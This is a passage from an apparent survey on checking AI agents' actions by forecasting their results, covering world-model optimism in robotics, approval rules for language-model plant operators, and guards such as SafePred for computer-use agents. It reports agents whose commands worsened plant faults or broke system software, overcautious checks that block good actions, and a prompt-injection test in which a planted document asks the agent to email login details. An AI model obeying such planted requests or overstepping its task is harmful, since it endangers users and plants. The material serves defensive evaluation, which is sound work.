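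That result matters for an earlier benchmark, *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the six alterations. *MiraBench* measured the optimism rate, which it calls *optimism bias*, in 12 versions of world models. Some models received the altered motor commands, and others received a description of the faulty action in words. Automated judges then scored the videos. The paper reports the share of failures that each model preserved, so the optimism rates below are 100% minus that share.

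| Model | Ordinary tasks shown as completed | Optimism rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, small | 14% | 51% |
| DreamDojo, small, after training on successes | 92% | 77% |
| DreamDojo, large | 18% | 87% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 64% |
| Happy Horse | 96% | 44% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 13% |

Training on successful runs made the small DreamDojo model much better at ordinary tasks, but also more likely to predict success when the actions would have failed. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a model learns what usually happens in a scene and gives this more weight than the action. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

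The exact rates are uncertain, partly because Yang and colleagues assume that the altered actions fail. When Xu and colleagues ran similarly altered actions, many succeeded, so some of the predicted successes may have been right, although the two groups used different robots. Wan 2.1 has the lowest optimism rate, but it also showed only 58% of ordinary tasks as completed, so the low rate may partly reflect a general difficulty with showing success. It also received the actions in words, which may make faults easier to recognise than motor commands do.

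### Results in simulation, before and after retraining

Xu and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy, a model that proposes robot movements and predicts their results. It outputs future images and a *value*, a score that should be higher when success is more likely. They used simulated robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO collection.

The researchers then tried to repair the model with a method they call CureWM. They kept its design and training objective but added to its ordinary training data 242 verified failures and 580 altered actions that had still succeeded, all from one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal. In the table, "after" is the repaired model and "before" is a copy given the same number of training steps on the ordinary data alone. An action counts as a predicted success if its value exceeds 0.5.

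| Task group | Failures / successes tested | Optimism rate, before → after | False rejection rate, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 484 / 1,196 | 79.55% → 30.17% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 367 / 443 | 64.0% → 47.7% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
| LIBERO-Object | 286 / 524 | 53.9% → 37.4% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 359 / 331 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

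Before the repair, AUROC was close to 0.5 everywhere, so the values barely helped predict which actions would fail. The repair helped most on LIBERO-Goal and had no effect on LIBERO-10. The improvement partly carried over to two groups, even though the repair had used no altered actions from them.

Suppose a team approves an action whenever its value exceeds 0.5. This rule only illustrates what the LIBERO-Goal figures would mean for approval. Xu and colleagues used the cut-off to diagnose the model and did not test an approval scheme.

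| | Failing actions approved | Successful actions approved | Share of approved actions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 484 | 1,196 | 29% |
| Check with the model before repair | 385 | 825 | 32% |
| Check with the model after repair | 146 | 742 | 16% |

Approving actions with the unrepaired model would be slightly worse than having no check. The model blocks 371 actions that would have succeeded, and the actions it approves fail more often than actions do without a check. This follows from the formula, since 0.80 and 0.31 add up to more than 1. The repaired model nearly halves the failure rate among approved actions, but it blocks 454 actions that would have succeeded.

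Whether blocking so many good actions is acceptable depends on how often the agent fails. The researchers built this test to contain many failures. Suppose instead that only 20 of a robot's 1,000 actions would fail, and that the two error rates stay the same. The repaired model would stop 14 of the 20 failures and block 372 good actions, about 27 for each failure it stops. That may be fine if a blocked action only gets a second look, but it would be intolerable on a busy production line.

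The 16% is also a favourable case. Xu and colleagues repeated the repair to produce four models, and the table shows the one with the lowest optimism rate. The other three ranged from 38% to 43%. At 43%, with the same false rejection rate, about 22% of approved actions would fail. Most of the test demonstrations had also appeared in the model's ordinary training data, although their altered versions had not. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations that were entirely absent from that data.

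### When low optimism means nothing

A predictor can have a low optimism rate and still lead to mostly bad approvals. On LIBERO-10, the repaired model gave a value above 0.5 to only 9 of the 359 failures, an optimism rate of 2.5%, but also to only 2 of the 331 successes. Under the same approval rule, 9 of the 11 approved actions (82%) would fail, compared with 52% if nobody checked.

The model's training may be part of the explanation. It discounts the value of a success by 1% for each remaining step, so a success 70 steps away is worth slightly less than 0.5. A fixed cut-off could therefore reject good actions just because the task is long. A lower cut-off would approve more of them, but with an AUROC of 0.49, it would approve failures at about the same rate.

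*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in video predictions. It compares two ways of telling a world model what the robot will do, either as a list of numbers or as rendered images of the planned motion. Each version predicted 50 successful and 50 failing runs in a simulator, and GPT-5.4 judged the videos. With numbers, the videos showed success for 1 of the 50 failing runs and none of the 50 successful ones. With rendered images, they showed success for 2 of the failing runs and 18 of the successful ones. The rendered-image version's optimism rate was twice as high, at 4%, but it was by far the better predictor, because 18 of the 20 actions it would approve really succeed, while the only action approved with the other version fails.

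### The same test on a real arm

Xu and colleagues also tested Ctrl-World on a Franka robot arm that picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere. They altered 40 scripted demonstrations to produce 140 new runs, of which 107 failed. They set aside ten of the demonstrations, along with their altered versions, for testing.

Ctrl-World predicts video but not a value, so the researchers needed another way to decide whether a prediction showed success. For each failing action, they used an image encoder to measure whether the predicted images were closer to real images of how that action ended or to real images of how the original successful action ended. Before any repair, the predictions for 65 of 71 known failures were closer to the successful ending.

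They then retrained the model on 90 failures and 24 successes from the altered runs, together with 31 unaltered successful runs. They also trained a comparison model for just as long on the unaltered runs alone. Over two rounds of testing with new demonstrations, the comparison model's predictions were closer to success for 27 of 30 failing actions, compared with 10 for the retrained model. When the researchers added only the 24 altered successes to the comparison model's training, its predictions still made all 15 failures in the first round look like successes. The improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from training on the failures, although the retrained model also had more data.

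Before trusting a measurement, the researchers check that the model's error in predicting successes is smaller than the difference between a real success and a real failure. If it isn't, the prediction is too inaccurate to show which outcome it depicts. Three of the four models failed this check at the start of the second round, which would have made the round's result meaningless, so the researchers trained all four further on successful runs in the new scene and tested them again. The same check led them to withdraw a conclusion from an earlier experiment with a sponge. Any team that tests video previews could use a similar check before counting errors.

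### What human raters saw

Resemblance to an image of success only roughly indicates what a reviewer would conclude, so Xu and colleagues showed predicted clips to three volunteers with no connection to the project. The volunteers didn't know which model had produced each clip and never saw the real outcome. They marked each clip as a success, a failure or unclear, and the researchers used the majority label.

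| | Model before repair | Model after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Failing actions that raters judged successful | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| The same clips by image resemblance | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Successful actions that raters judged successful | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The three raters agreed closely, and none chose "unclear". Before the repair, people would have approved about half of the failing actions based on the preview. This is well below the 87% measured by image resemblance for the same clips, so a model's measured optimism depends partly on who or what judges its previews. A team that plans to use human reviewers should test with people, ideally under working conditions, since a busy operator may accept a plausible clip more readily than these volunteers did.

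Zero out of 15 is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the repaired model is safe. If its true optimism rate for human viewers were 18%, a test of 15 independent failures would have about a 5% chance of finding no optimistic predictions. The five successful clips are too few to estimate the rate of false rejections.

### What the repair depends on

Results varied by type of alteration. On LIBERO-Goal, the repair raised AUROC from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips but left it at about 0.5 for shaking at contact. For tilted wrists, AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false rejections nearly doubled, from 35% to 68%. An overall score would hide these differences, so a team should report results separately for each kind of failure it expects.

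Failures of a kind missing from the training data are a particular concern. When the researchers left all the wrist-tilt examples out of training and tested on wrist-tilt failures, the optimism rate fell from 83% to 75% in one set and rose from 58% to 70% in another. On the real arm, a repair made with the cup did not help when the robot had to pick up a cube.

The source of the failures also affected optimism. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures made by altering demonstrations with training on 140 that occurred while the robot was acting on its own policy. After equal training, the altered demonstrations had reduced optimism from 79% to 47%, while the robot's own failures had reduced it only to 67%. The researchers suspect that sharing the same opening movements between a success and a failure helps, but the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

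A careless repair can look better than a good one when the model is tested on failures from its training data. In one experiment, the researchers labelled every altered action as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model had an optimism rate of 10% on failures from the training data, compared with 17% for the properly repaired model. But it had mostly learned to predict failure, and gave successful actions an average value of just 0.15. On new failures its optimism rate was 58%, nearly twice that of the properly repaired model.

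Retraining can also make the agent perform worse when the same network both acts and predicts. In another simulator, retraining that focused on grasping reduced the model's success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Further training raised it to 26. A team could avoid the problem by retraining a separate copy of the model and using that copy only for previews.

### Separating the predictor's errors from the reviewer's

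A team can find out how many wrong verdicts are due to the reviewer by showing the same reviewer real footage of the actions instead of previews. Real footage is in effect a perfect preview, so any mistakes that remain are not caused by errors in prediction.

Kim and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They used 256 clips of a simulated humanoid robot performing 22 household tasks and showed the judge 12 frames from each clip. It identified the outcome correctly for 81.6% of the clips recorded from the simulator. For predicted clips, its accuracy was 64.5% with the version of the world model that receives numbers and 66.4% with the one that receives rendered images.

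Even with a perfect predictor, this reviewer would therefore have been wrong on 47 of the 256 clips. Some of those mistakes may have occurred because the recording ends before the outcome is visible. A longer preview would help with those, and a better judge or more frames might help with the rest. Imperfect prediction lowers accuracy by roughly another 16 percentage points. The two sources of error are of similar size here, so improving only the world model would address about half of the problem.

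The researchers also selected 160 clips, half of them successes, that the judge had classified correctly from the real footage. On the predicted versions of these clips, its accuracy was 70.6% with numbers and 75.0% with rendered images. Because the judge was right about the real footage in every case, most of these errors probably come from the predictor. This smaller set is therefore better for comparing predictors, while the full set gives a better estimate of how the whole review would perform.

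### How many failures to test

A test needs more failures than most of these studies could collect on real hardware. If a predictor shows none of *n* independent failures as a success, the team can be 95% confident that its optimism rate is below roughly 3/*n*. At that confidence, showing that the rate is below 10% takes about 30 failures without a mistake, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. Failures from the same few starting scenes provide less evidence, because a predictor that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the others. The 484 failures in the LIBERO-Goal test, for example, came from only 45 demonstrations.

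## Writing the approval rule: lessons from process control

A team that has measured its predictor's errors still has to decide which previews are good enough to act on. Chemical plants are useful for studying that decision because their engineers have already set numerical limits for temperatures, pressures and tank levels. Crossing the first limit triggers an alarm, and crossing a more extreme one makes an independent safety system shut equipment down. A checking program can compare a forecast with these limits directly, whereas an operator with a predictive display has to judge the trend by eye.

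### Four kinds of rule

A *limit rule* blocks an action if its preview crosses a safety limit. A *comparison rule* blocks an action if its preview is worse than the preview of doing nothing, usually by more than some tolerance. A *recovery rule* approves an action only if the preview shows the plant returning to normal. A *best-candidate rule* ranks several actions by their previews and approves the top one.

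These rules can give different results for the same preview. Suppose a pressure is normally 1.0 and the plant shuts down at 2.0. After a fault, the pressure will climb to 1.5 and stay there if nobody acts. Suppose also that the comparison rule allows a peak up to 0.2 above 1.5, so up to 1.7.

| Preview of the action | Limit rule | Comparison rule | Recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pressure peaks at 1.75, then returns to 1.0 | Approve | Block | Approve |
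| B: pressure settles at 1.4 | Approve | Approve | Block |
| C: pressure settles at 1.6 | Approve | Approve | Block |

A best-candidate rule would pick A if it ranked the actions by final pressure and B if it ranked them by peak pressure.

The limit rule is the easiest to write and probably the weakest, since it approves action C, which only makes things worse. The comparison rule also approves C because of its tolerance, and it blocks A, the only action that fixes the problem. The recovery rule correctly approves A but refuses B, a modest improvement that might leave more time to fix the problem. Unless doing nothing is one of the candidates, a best-candidate rule always approves some action, as FOREWARN did with its six robot plans.

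Most real systems combine several checks, and a good result on one should not make up for failing another. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating language models' advice to plant operators, gives predicted consequences 30% of the weight in an overall score. If every action received a score, one with disastrous consequences and full marks elsewhere would get 0.70 out of 1. The framework therefore scores only the actions that pass every safety check, to compare them with each other. It also fixes the forecast's minimum length in advance, so an agent can't leave out delayed harm by asking for a shorter forecast.

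Some checks on an action don't require predicting its consequences. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks on a plant's structure from checks by simulation. A structural check can establish almost instantly that a valve exists, or that the plant may move from one operating mode to another. A simulation takes longer, but it can catch problems that a structural check can't, such as a new temperature target that is unreachable because the cooling is already at its maximum. It therefore makes sense to run the structural check first.

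### The OperAItor plant

Vyas and Mercangöz built OperAItor to compare ways of checking a language model's commands on the same faults. Its simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a heated reactor and purifies the product in a distillation column. The simulation has 113 variables, eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pumps, each with a spare. Eleven automatic protections, or *interlocks*, override the plant's controls when a reading passes a limit, and six of them stop the plant. The agent can't disable the interlocks. It can change a control loop's target or the feed rate, start a spare pump, operate some emergency equipment or do nothing.

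Ten of the 20 scenarios have a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a biased pressure sensor, and the other ten combine two or three. To set how long the faults last, the researchers first ran each scenario without an agent. If the plant stopped, they kept every fault active until at least ten minutes after the stop, so the agent could not succeed just by waiting. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios end in a plant stop.

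When monitoring detects a fault, the agent makes a proposal. If the check refuses it, the agent gets feedback and can try again, up to four proposals in all.

| Check | What a proposal needs for approval | What happens if all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | A valid command | The agent corrects invalid commands, but nothing tests their effects |
| Language-model judge | Acceptance by a second call to the same model | No new command |
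| Digital twin | Recovery in a 30-minute simulation | The best proposal runs if its preview beats doing nothing |
| Rules | Sound evidence, authority and procedure | No new command |
| Rules plus prediction | The same, plus a 30-minute simulation with no limit crossed and no large loss of safety margin | No new command |

The rules come from ADMIT, the approach behind *ADMITBench*. The agent has to submit a record with each proposal, and an ordinary program checks the record through a series of gates. Gate T0 checks that the record is complete. T1 checks that the evidence it cites exists in a log of trusted plant data, and the agent's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. T2 checks that the record names the relevant hazard. T3 checks whether the agent has authority for the action, whether the plant is in a suitable operating mode, and whether the agent has followed the required procedure.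 T4 is the first gate to use a forecast, and only the last configuration includes it.

The digital-twin check begins with a recovery rule, which requires the abnormal readings to return to acceptable values and stay there for at least two minutes, without crossing a protective limit or setting off a new high-priority alarm. In the first set of experiments, the agent's first proposal was accepted under this rule in only 3% of decisions, so the system relied heavily on revised proposals and on the fallback, a best-candidate rule.

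The fallback compares previews using a fixed order of criteria. A preview without a plant stop beats one with a stop, and a later stop beats an earlier one. Ties go to the preview with fewer unresolved problems, then to the one that spends less time outside the acceptable operating region, and finally to the one with less abnormal readings. Unlike in a weighted average, better readings can never outweigh a plant stop. If the winning preview beats doing nothing, the system executes the previewed action and schedules another decision ten minutes later.

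### The margin calculation

T4 combines a limit rule with a comparison rule. For a variable with an upper limit *L*, a normal value *n* and a predicted value *s*, the safety margin is

*m* = (*L* − *s*) / (*L* − *n*)

The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. T4 computes the lowest margin that any monitored variable reaches during the 30 minutes, once with the action and once without it. It blocks the action if a variable crosses a limit in the preview, or if the lowest margin with the action is more than 0.2 below the lowest margin without it.

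In the earlier example, doing nothing lets the pressure peak at 1.5, so the lowest margin is (2.0 − 1.5) / (2.0 − 1.0) = 0.5. Action A raises the peak to 1.75, which reduces the lowest margin to 0.25. This loss of 0.25 exceeds 0.2, so T4 blocks the action even though its preview crosses no limit and ends in recovery.

The pressure in OperAItor's distillation column is normally 1.0 bar, and the plant stops at 1.35 bar, so a loss of 0.2 is a rise of only 0.07 bar. A larger tolerance would allow more actions that raise the pressure temporarily before it recovers, but also more that only make things worse.

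Taking the lowest margin across all variables can miss a large drop in one of them. Suppose a leaking drum will reach a margin of 0.1 whatever the agent does. An action could then reduce the reactor's pressure margin from 0.9 to 0.1 without lowering the overall minimum, and T4 would approve it. Comparing each variable's margin separately would prevent this.

T4 is also very strict when the plant is already in serious trouble. Suppose the plant will stop in 12 minutes if nothing is done, and an action would delay the stop until 25 minutes from now. T4 blocks the action because its preview still crosses a limit. The digital twin's ranking puts the later stop first, which seems better here because the extra 13 minutes might be long enough for someone to repair the fault.

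### What the 500 runs found

The experiments used two protocols. Under protocol 1, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while the monitoring system still detected a fault. Under protocol 2, it normally decided once per fault and decided again only after a new high-priority alarm or pump failure. Protocol 2 also replaced the language model that diagnosed faults with a fixed program, and gave the agent clearer feedback on refused plans. Each cell in the table covers the 20 scenarios, for 500 runs in total.

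| Plant stops in 20 scenarios | No check | Judge | Digital twin | Rules | Rules plus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, protocol 1 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, protocol 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, protocol 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, protocol 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, protocol 2 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Prediction looks most useful in the first row, and individual runs show why. In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column leaks. With no check, GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, which made the system drain it faster. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, but would have lasted until about 46 with no agent. In the digital-twin configuration, the agent instead reduced the feed and the demand on the drum, and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

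In another scenario, a hydrogen vent loses most of its capacity. The unchecked agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target. The plant withstood the fault itself, but the agent's changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the drum level fell too low at about 237 minutes. The judge approved similar changes, and the plant stopped at about 246 minutes. With the twin, the plant kept running. An agent that focuses on the reading behind the alarm can easily cause trouble elsewhere in the plant, and a simulation of the whole plant can reveal this.

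The twin's advantage mostly disappears under protocol 2. GPT-5 nano without a check caused seven stops instead of nine, and the twin did no better. One likely reason is that an agent with fewer turns has fewer chances to do harm. But the diagnosis and feedback also changed, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

The number seven recurs because most configurations failed in the same seven scenarios. Four involve a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns the column's vapour back into liquid, and three involve the drum leak. In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its safe range in the four cooling cases, though a combination of actions might still work. A check can block a harmful command, but it can't provide a remedy that the agent hasn't come up with or isn't allowed to carry out.

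The results for Llama support the same conclusion. With the twin, 12 of the 20 runs ended in a stop, even though the twin was a perfect copy of the plant. With the rules, which predict nothing, only seven did. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked Llama agent never intervened, while the version with rules started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Blocking bad commands can't explain this difference, because the unchecked agent issued no commands to block. Filling in the required record and receiving specific feedback probably led the model to the right action, and a different planning stage may also have helped.

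The rules therefore work partly as instructions to the agent and are less effective as a barrier. When the researchers submitted 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals, the gates blocked 12. Vyas and Mercangöz also co-wrote *ADMITBench*, so a test by another group would be valuable.

Adding prediction to the rules resulted in one or two more stops for GPT-5 nano and Llama, one fewer for Qwen and no change for Mistral. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once, so differences this small could easily be chance. Even the drop from nine stops to five in the first row is only suggestive. The judge did worst, with two more stops than no check in two of the five rows and one fewer in only one. It approved some proposals that led to stops and refused others that could have helped. All four models are small and far behind the best models of late 2026, so a stronger judge might do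 better.

The researchers also estimated savings compared with having no agent. Over the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano under protocol 1 saved $179,000 without a check and $260,000 with the twin. These figures add little information to the counts of stops, because an assumed cost of $20,000 per stop accounts for about 90% of the loss without an agent.

When the faults persist and nobody acts, nine of the 18 stops come more than 30 minutes after the first fault. A limit rule with a 30-minute horizon, applied as soon as the fault appeared, would therefore accept doing nothing in those nine scenarios. The twin's recovery rule is less vulnerable because it also requires the existing alarms to clear.

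### When the model doesn't match the plant

OperAItor's twin used the same equations as the plant and began each simulation from the plant's exact state. The only information it lacked was which faults would start later and when current ones would end. A real twin has to estimate the current state from sensors, and its equations are always somewhat wrong, so the results are roughly the best that a 30-minute forecast could achieve with these agents and rules.

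The comparison rule has some protection against model error. Suppose the twin's pressure forecasts are always 0.2 too low. Doing nothing and action A now appear to peak at 1.3 and 1.55, but the loss of margin is still 0.25, so T4 gives the same result. The limit rule has no such protection. If doing nothing would really peak at 1.95 and an action at 2.1, the twin predicts 1.75 and 1.9. Neither preview crosses the limit and the loss of margin is only 0.15, so T4 approves the action, and the plant stops when it would have kept running without it. The comparison rule also doesn't help if the twin is wrong about the action's own effect, because that error appears in only one of the two previews.

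The clearest measurements of model error come from simulated vehicles rather than plants. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a safety filter overrides a vehicle's commands when its model indicates that the vehicle could leave a corridor. With the correct value for tyre grip, the vehicle completed all 30 trials at every level of grip tested. An error of about 0.10 did no harm. At a true grip of 0.92, an error of 0.20 led to violations in 40% of trials when the assumed value was too low and 43% when too high. With an error of 0.30, about 90% of trials failed whether the value was too low or too high.

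A pessimistic model was about as dangerous here as an optimistic one, because the filter intervened too much and its cautious commands could themselves take the vehicle out of the corridor. The run with the faulty vent suggests that a plant operator who cuts the feed at every hint of trouble could have the same problem.

Another filter tolerated model error much better. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests on 16 obstacle layouts with models that assumed a friction of 1.0. When the real value was 0.70, the planner was unsafe on seven layouts without the filter and one with it. At 0.85, the counts were three and zero. So a check with an inaccurate model can still be much better than no check. These filters correct a vehicle's movements continuously instead of approving a plan once, and their numbers shouldn't be applied to a chemical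 plant. But two filters with broadly similar purposes differed greatly in how much error they could tolerate, so a team has good reason to test its own check with deliberately wrong models.

Evidence from real equipment is limited. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) had language models control two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. GPT-3.5's average temperature error was 0.62 degrees on a digital twin and 1.03 on the real heaters. A conventional controller's error also rose, from 0.21 to 0.76, so the real heaters were harder to control for both. Decisions took an average of 12 seconds with the twin and 34 seconds with the hardware. The twin paused for the model, but the real heaters kept changing temperature during the review, and the new readings conflicted with the model's predictions, which led to more retries.

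The same study gives a reason not to let the language model do the physics. In one comparison, the heat equations gave a rise of 0.5 degrees between the 3rd and the 30th second, while the language model predicted 3.7. The model left heat loss out of some of its calculations.

A team can build an allowance for model error into the approval rule. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a condition of this form, where *h* is a measure of safety that falls to zero at the edge of the safe region:

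*h*(predicted next state) − *c* ≥ (1 − *γ*) × *h*(current state)

Here *γ* sets what fraction of the current margin one step may use up, and *c* is the allowance for error. If the current margin is 0.5, *γ* is 0.2 and *c* is zero, the predicted margin must be at least 0.4. With *c* at 0.1, it must be at least 0.5, so the rule rejects any action predicted to reduce the margin. Recording how far the real margin falls short of the prediction helps the team choose *c*. A large allowance blocks useful actions, and the vehicle results show that caution isn't always safe.

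Another approach is to run the preview with several versions of the model. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a check on new controller settings for machines that process material on rollers. The settings must keep every variable within its limits, must not make control worse, and must perform acceptably in the worst case across a range of values for the uncertain model parameters.

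Neither method deals with a fault that is missing from the model. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) point out that a twin can test actions only against faults someone has already modelled. If the fault is unfamiliar, a reassuring preview may describe a different problem from the one in the plant.

### When every proposal fails or time runs out

The early designs show why a team should check how the code handles the last refusal, as well as reading the description. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that proposes an action, simulates it, and tries again if a validator refuses it. According to the text, a safety system takes over if the retries run out. But the published algorithm for the experiment instead sends the refused action to the plant, in a step labelled "Force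 execution". With GPT-4o and a plain-text description of the plant, the experiment needed only one retry, so this step may never have mattered there. In a real plant, it would remove the protection when the agent had failed to find a safe action.

The heater study has a milder version of the same mismatch. Its general design hands control to a cautious fallback or a human operator when the retries run out, but the experiment applied the best available action instead. That is reasonable for a pair of laboratory heaters, but in a reactor the best of several unacceptable actions may be worse than doing nothing.

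By 2026, *From Detection to Action* had a proper handover, in which a fixed fallback policy takes over after five retries. The researchers count such a run as a failure even if the plant keeps working, which is right because a good safety system could otherwise hide a bad agent. In one test on a simulated reactor, the cooling valve was stuck almost closed. GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable action in all ten runs, usually after about two retries. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four, and none of its runs that needed a retry recovered.

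More retries would probably not have helped GPT-4o-mini much. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend telling the agent which limit the proposal crossed, by how much, and through which piece of equipment. They also suggest stopping when the agent keeps failing for the same reason, rather than after a fixed number of attempts.

OperAItor sends no new command after most failed reviews, which is acceptable only because other protection remains in place. Doing nothing leads to a plant stop in 18 of its 20 scenarios, and the interlocks turn a possible accident into an expensive shutdown. A system without independent interlocks needs an active fallback, such as a tested shutdown sequence. *ADMITBench* treats holding, verifying a reading and escalating to a person as valid proposals, so an agent doesn't have to invent an intervention to pass. An agent can't gain extra authority by arguing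 that the situation demands it.

The approval rule should limit time as well as retries. If the plant will reach a dangerous state in seven minutes and a safe shutdown takes two, the review has to finish within five. OperAItor's tests didn't include this time pressure because the researchers stopped the plant's clock during each decision. In the fastest scenario, a failed pump stops the plant 6.9 minutes after the fault. Mistral with the digital twin took an average of 6.75 minutes per decision on the researchers' computer, so approval would often have come too late if the clock had been running.

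## Automated prediction checks for language-model agents

Automated checks for language-model agents use a model both to forecast what an action would do and to judge whether the result would break a rule. They use a model for the judgment because an agent that edits files or sends email mostly works under written rules, such as a ban on revealing personal data, and no instrument measures how close an action comes to breaking one. In a chemical plant, by contrast, a program can compare the forecast with numerical limits.

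### How SafePred checks an action

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a check for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They designed it for actions that look harmless but cause trouble later. In one case they observed, an agent setting up a Python project tried to change the computer's main version of Python to get the code running. This looks like a routine upgrade, but the package manager and other services depend on the old version and would stop working.

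The check works as follows:

1. Before the task, a language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. The researchers add a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes an action. The predictor receives it along with the task, the rules, the agent's plan, a text description of the screen and up to seven recent steps.
3. The predictor writes a short-term forecast of what will change on the screen.
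4. It then writes a long-term forecast. It doesn't simulate later screens one by one, but estimates whether the action will advance the task, stall it, lead away from it or create an obstacle that nobody can undo.
5. It lists the rules that these consequences would break, explains why, and gives a risk score.
6. If the score is 0.7 or lower, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives the explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes another action.

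The published algorithm limits the number of attempts but doesn't specify what happens after the last one.

In one test, the agent had to set tab stops in a document that contained a planted request to email the user's login details to an "assistant". The agent proposed opening Gmail and sending the task's instructions to that address. The predictor gave this a risk score of 0.8, so the check blocked it and told the agent to ignore the request. The agent then proposed opening the Format menu, which scored zero. In another test, the agent was about to run a script that needed an administrator's password. The predictor forecast that the agent would guess by typing the word "password", which could later turn up in a log. The check blocked the action, and the agent waited for the user to type the real password.

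The score measures more than danger because it also depends on whether an action serves the task. An agent that kept clicking the same bookmark button also got 0.8, because it was stuck in a loop. Some blocks therefore make the agent more effective without making it safer.

### Results on OS-Harm and WASP

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. They used 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark. In these tasks, the danger comes from planted instructions or from the agent's own bad decisions. WASP has 84 web tasks, all with planted instructions. HarmonyGuard, an earlier system with the same lead researcher, checks actions against written rules without forecasting.

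| | OS-Harm: obeyed rules | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: obeyed rules | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| Safety prompt only | 95% | 16% | 77% | 55% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

These large gains are weak evidence for foresight, because the researchers class every risk in WASP as immediate. When the guards labelled recorded WASP actions as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. Since they were almost equally accurate, SafePred's big lead in completed tasks probably comes from the guidance it gives the agent.

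Delayed harm is the better test, and the researchers put 44 of the OS-Harm tasks in that category. The agent obeyed the rules in 41 of them without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. The paper lists a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but that is its rate on all 100. The paper's other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without a guard. Without the long-term forecast, the agent again obeyed the rules in 41 tasks and completed 10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks contain little delayed harm.

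With the safety prompt and no forecast, the agent also complied perfectly on the 44 tasks, but it completed only one of them. An agent that gets almost nothing done rarely breaks a rule, which makes nearly every result in this field harder to interpret.

Compared with running without a guard, SafePred raised average token use from 133,000 to 248,000 (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes) and average running time from 79 to 233 seconds. HarmonyGuard took just as long.

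An outside test was much less favourable. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran SafePred on four other benchmarks, where it intervened in only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs. They were promoting a rival system, and their measure is harder to score well on because it counts only unsafe runs, while a compliance rate also counts tasks that would have gone well without a guard. Even so, SafePred is unlikely to reach 98% compliance on a new kind of task.

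### Four other designs

SafePred writes its forecasts in words, and in tests by Lin and colleagues each check took between 7 and 19 seconds. DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds. It is a latent world model that predicts how the proposed action would change its compressed record of the run. It then computes one score for whether the action is hazardous and another for whether the run is heading towards a hazard. DreamGuard blocks the action if the hazard score is high, and puts it on hold if smaller warnings build up. It intervened in 74% to 96% of unsafe runs on the four benchmarks, but also in 4% to 29% of safe ones. People can't read its forecasts, and it doesn't suggest a safer action.

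*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that use phone apps and writes its forecasts in words. It trains one model to screen the user's instruction and then forecast the result of each tap. If the model labels an action unsafe, the task ends, whereas SafePred would ask for another proposal, so a false rejection in SeerGuard stops the whole task. The paper's combined scores imply that SeerGuard raised the share of high-risk tasks refused by an agent running on GPT-5.1 from 49% to 69%, but lowered the share of low-risk tasks it completed from 92% to 65%. The forecasts were fairly good. The model correctly answered 76% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83% for people.

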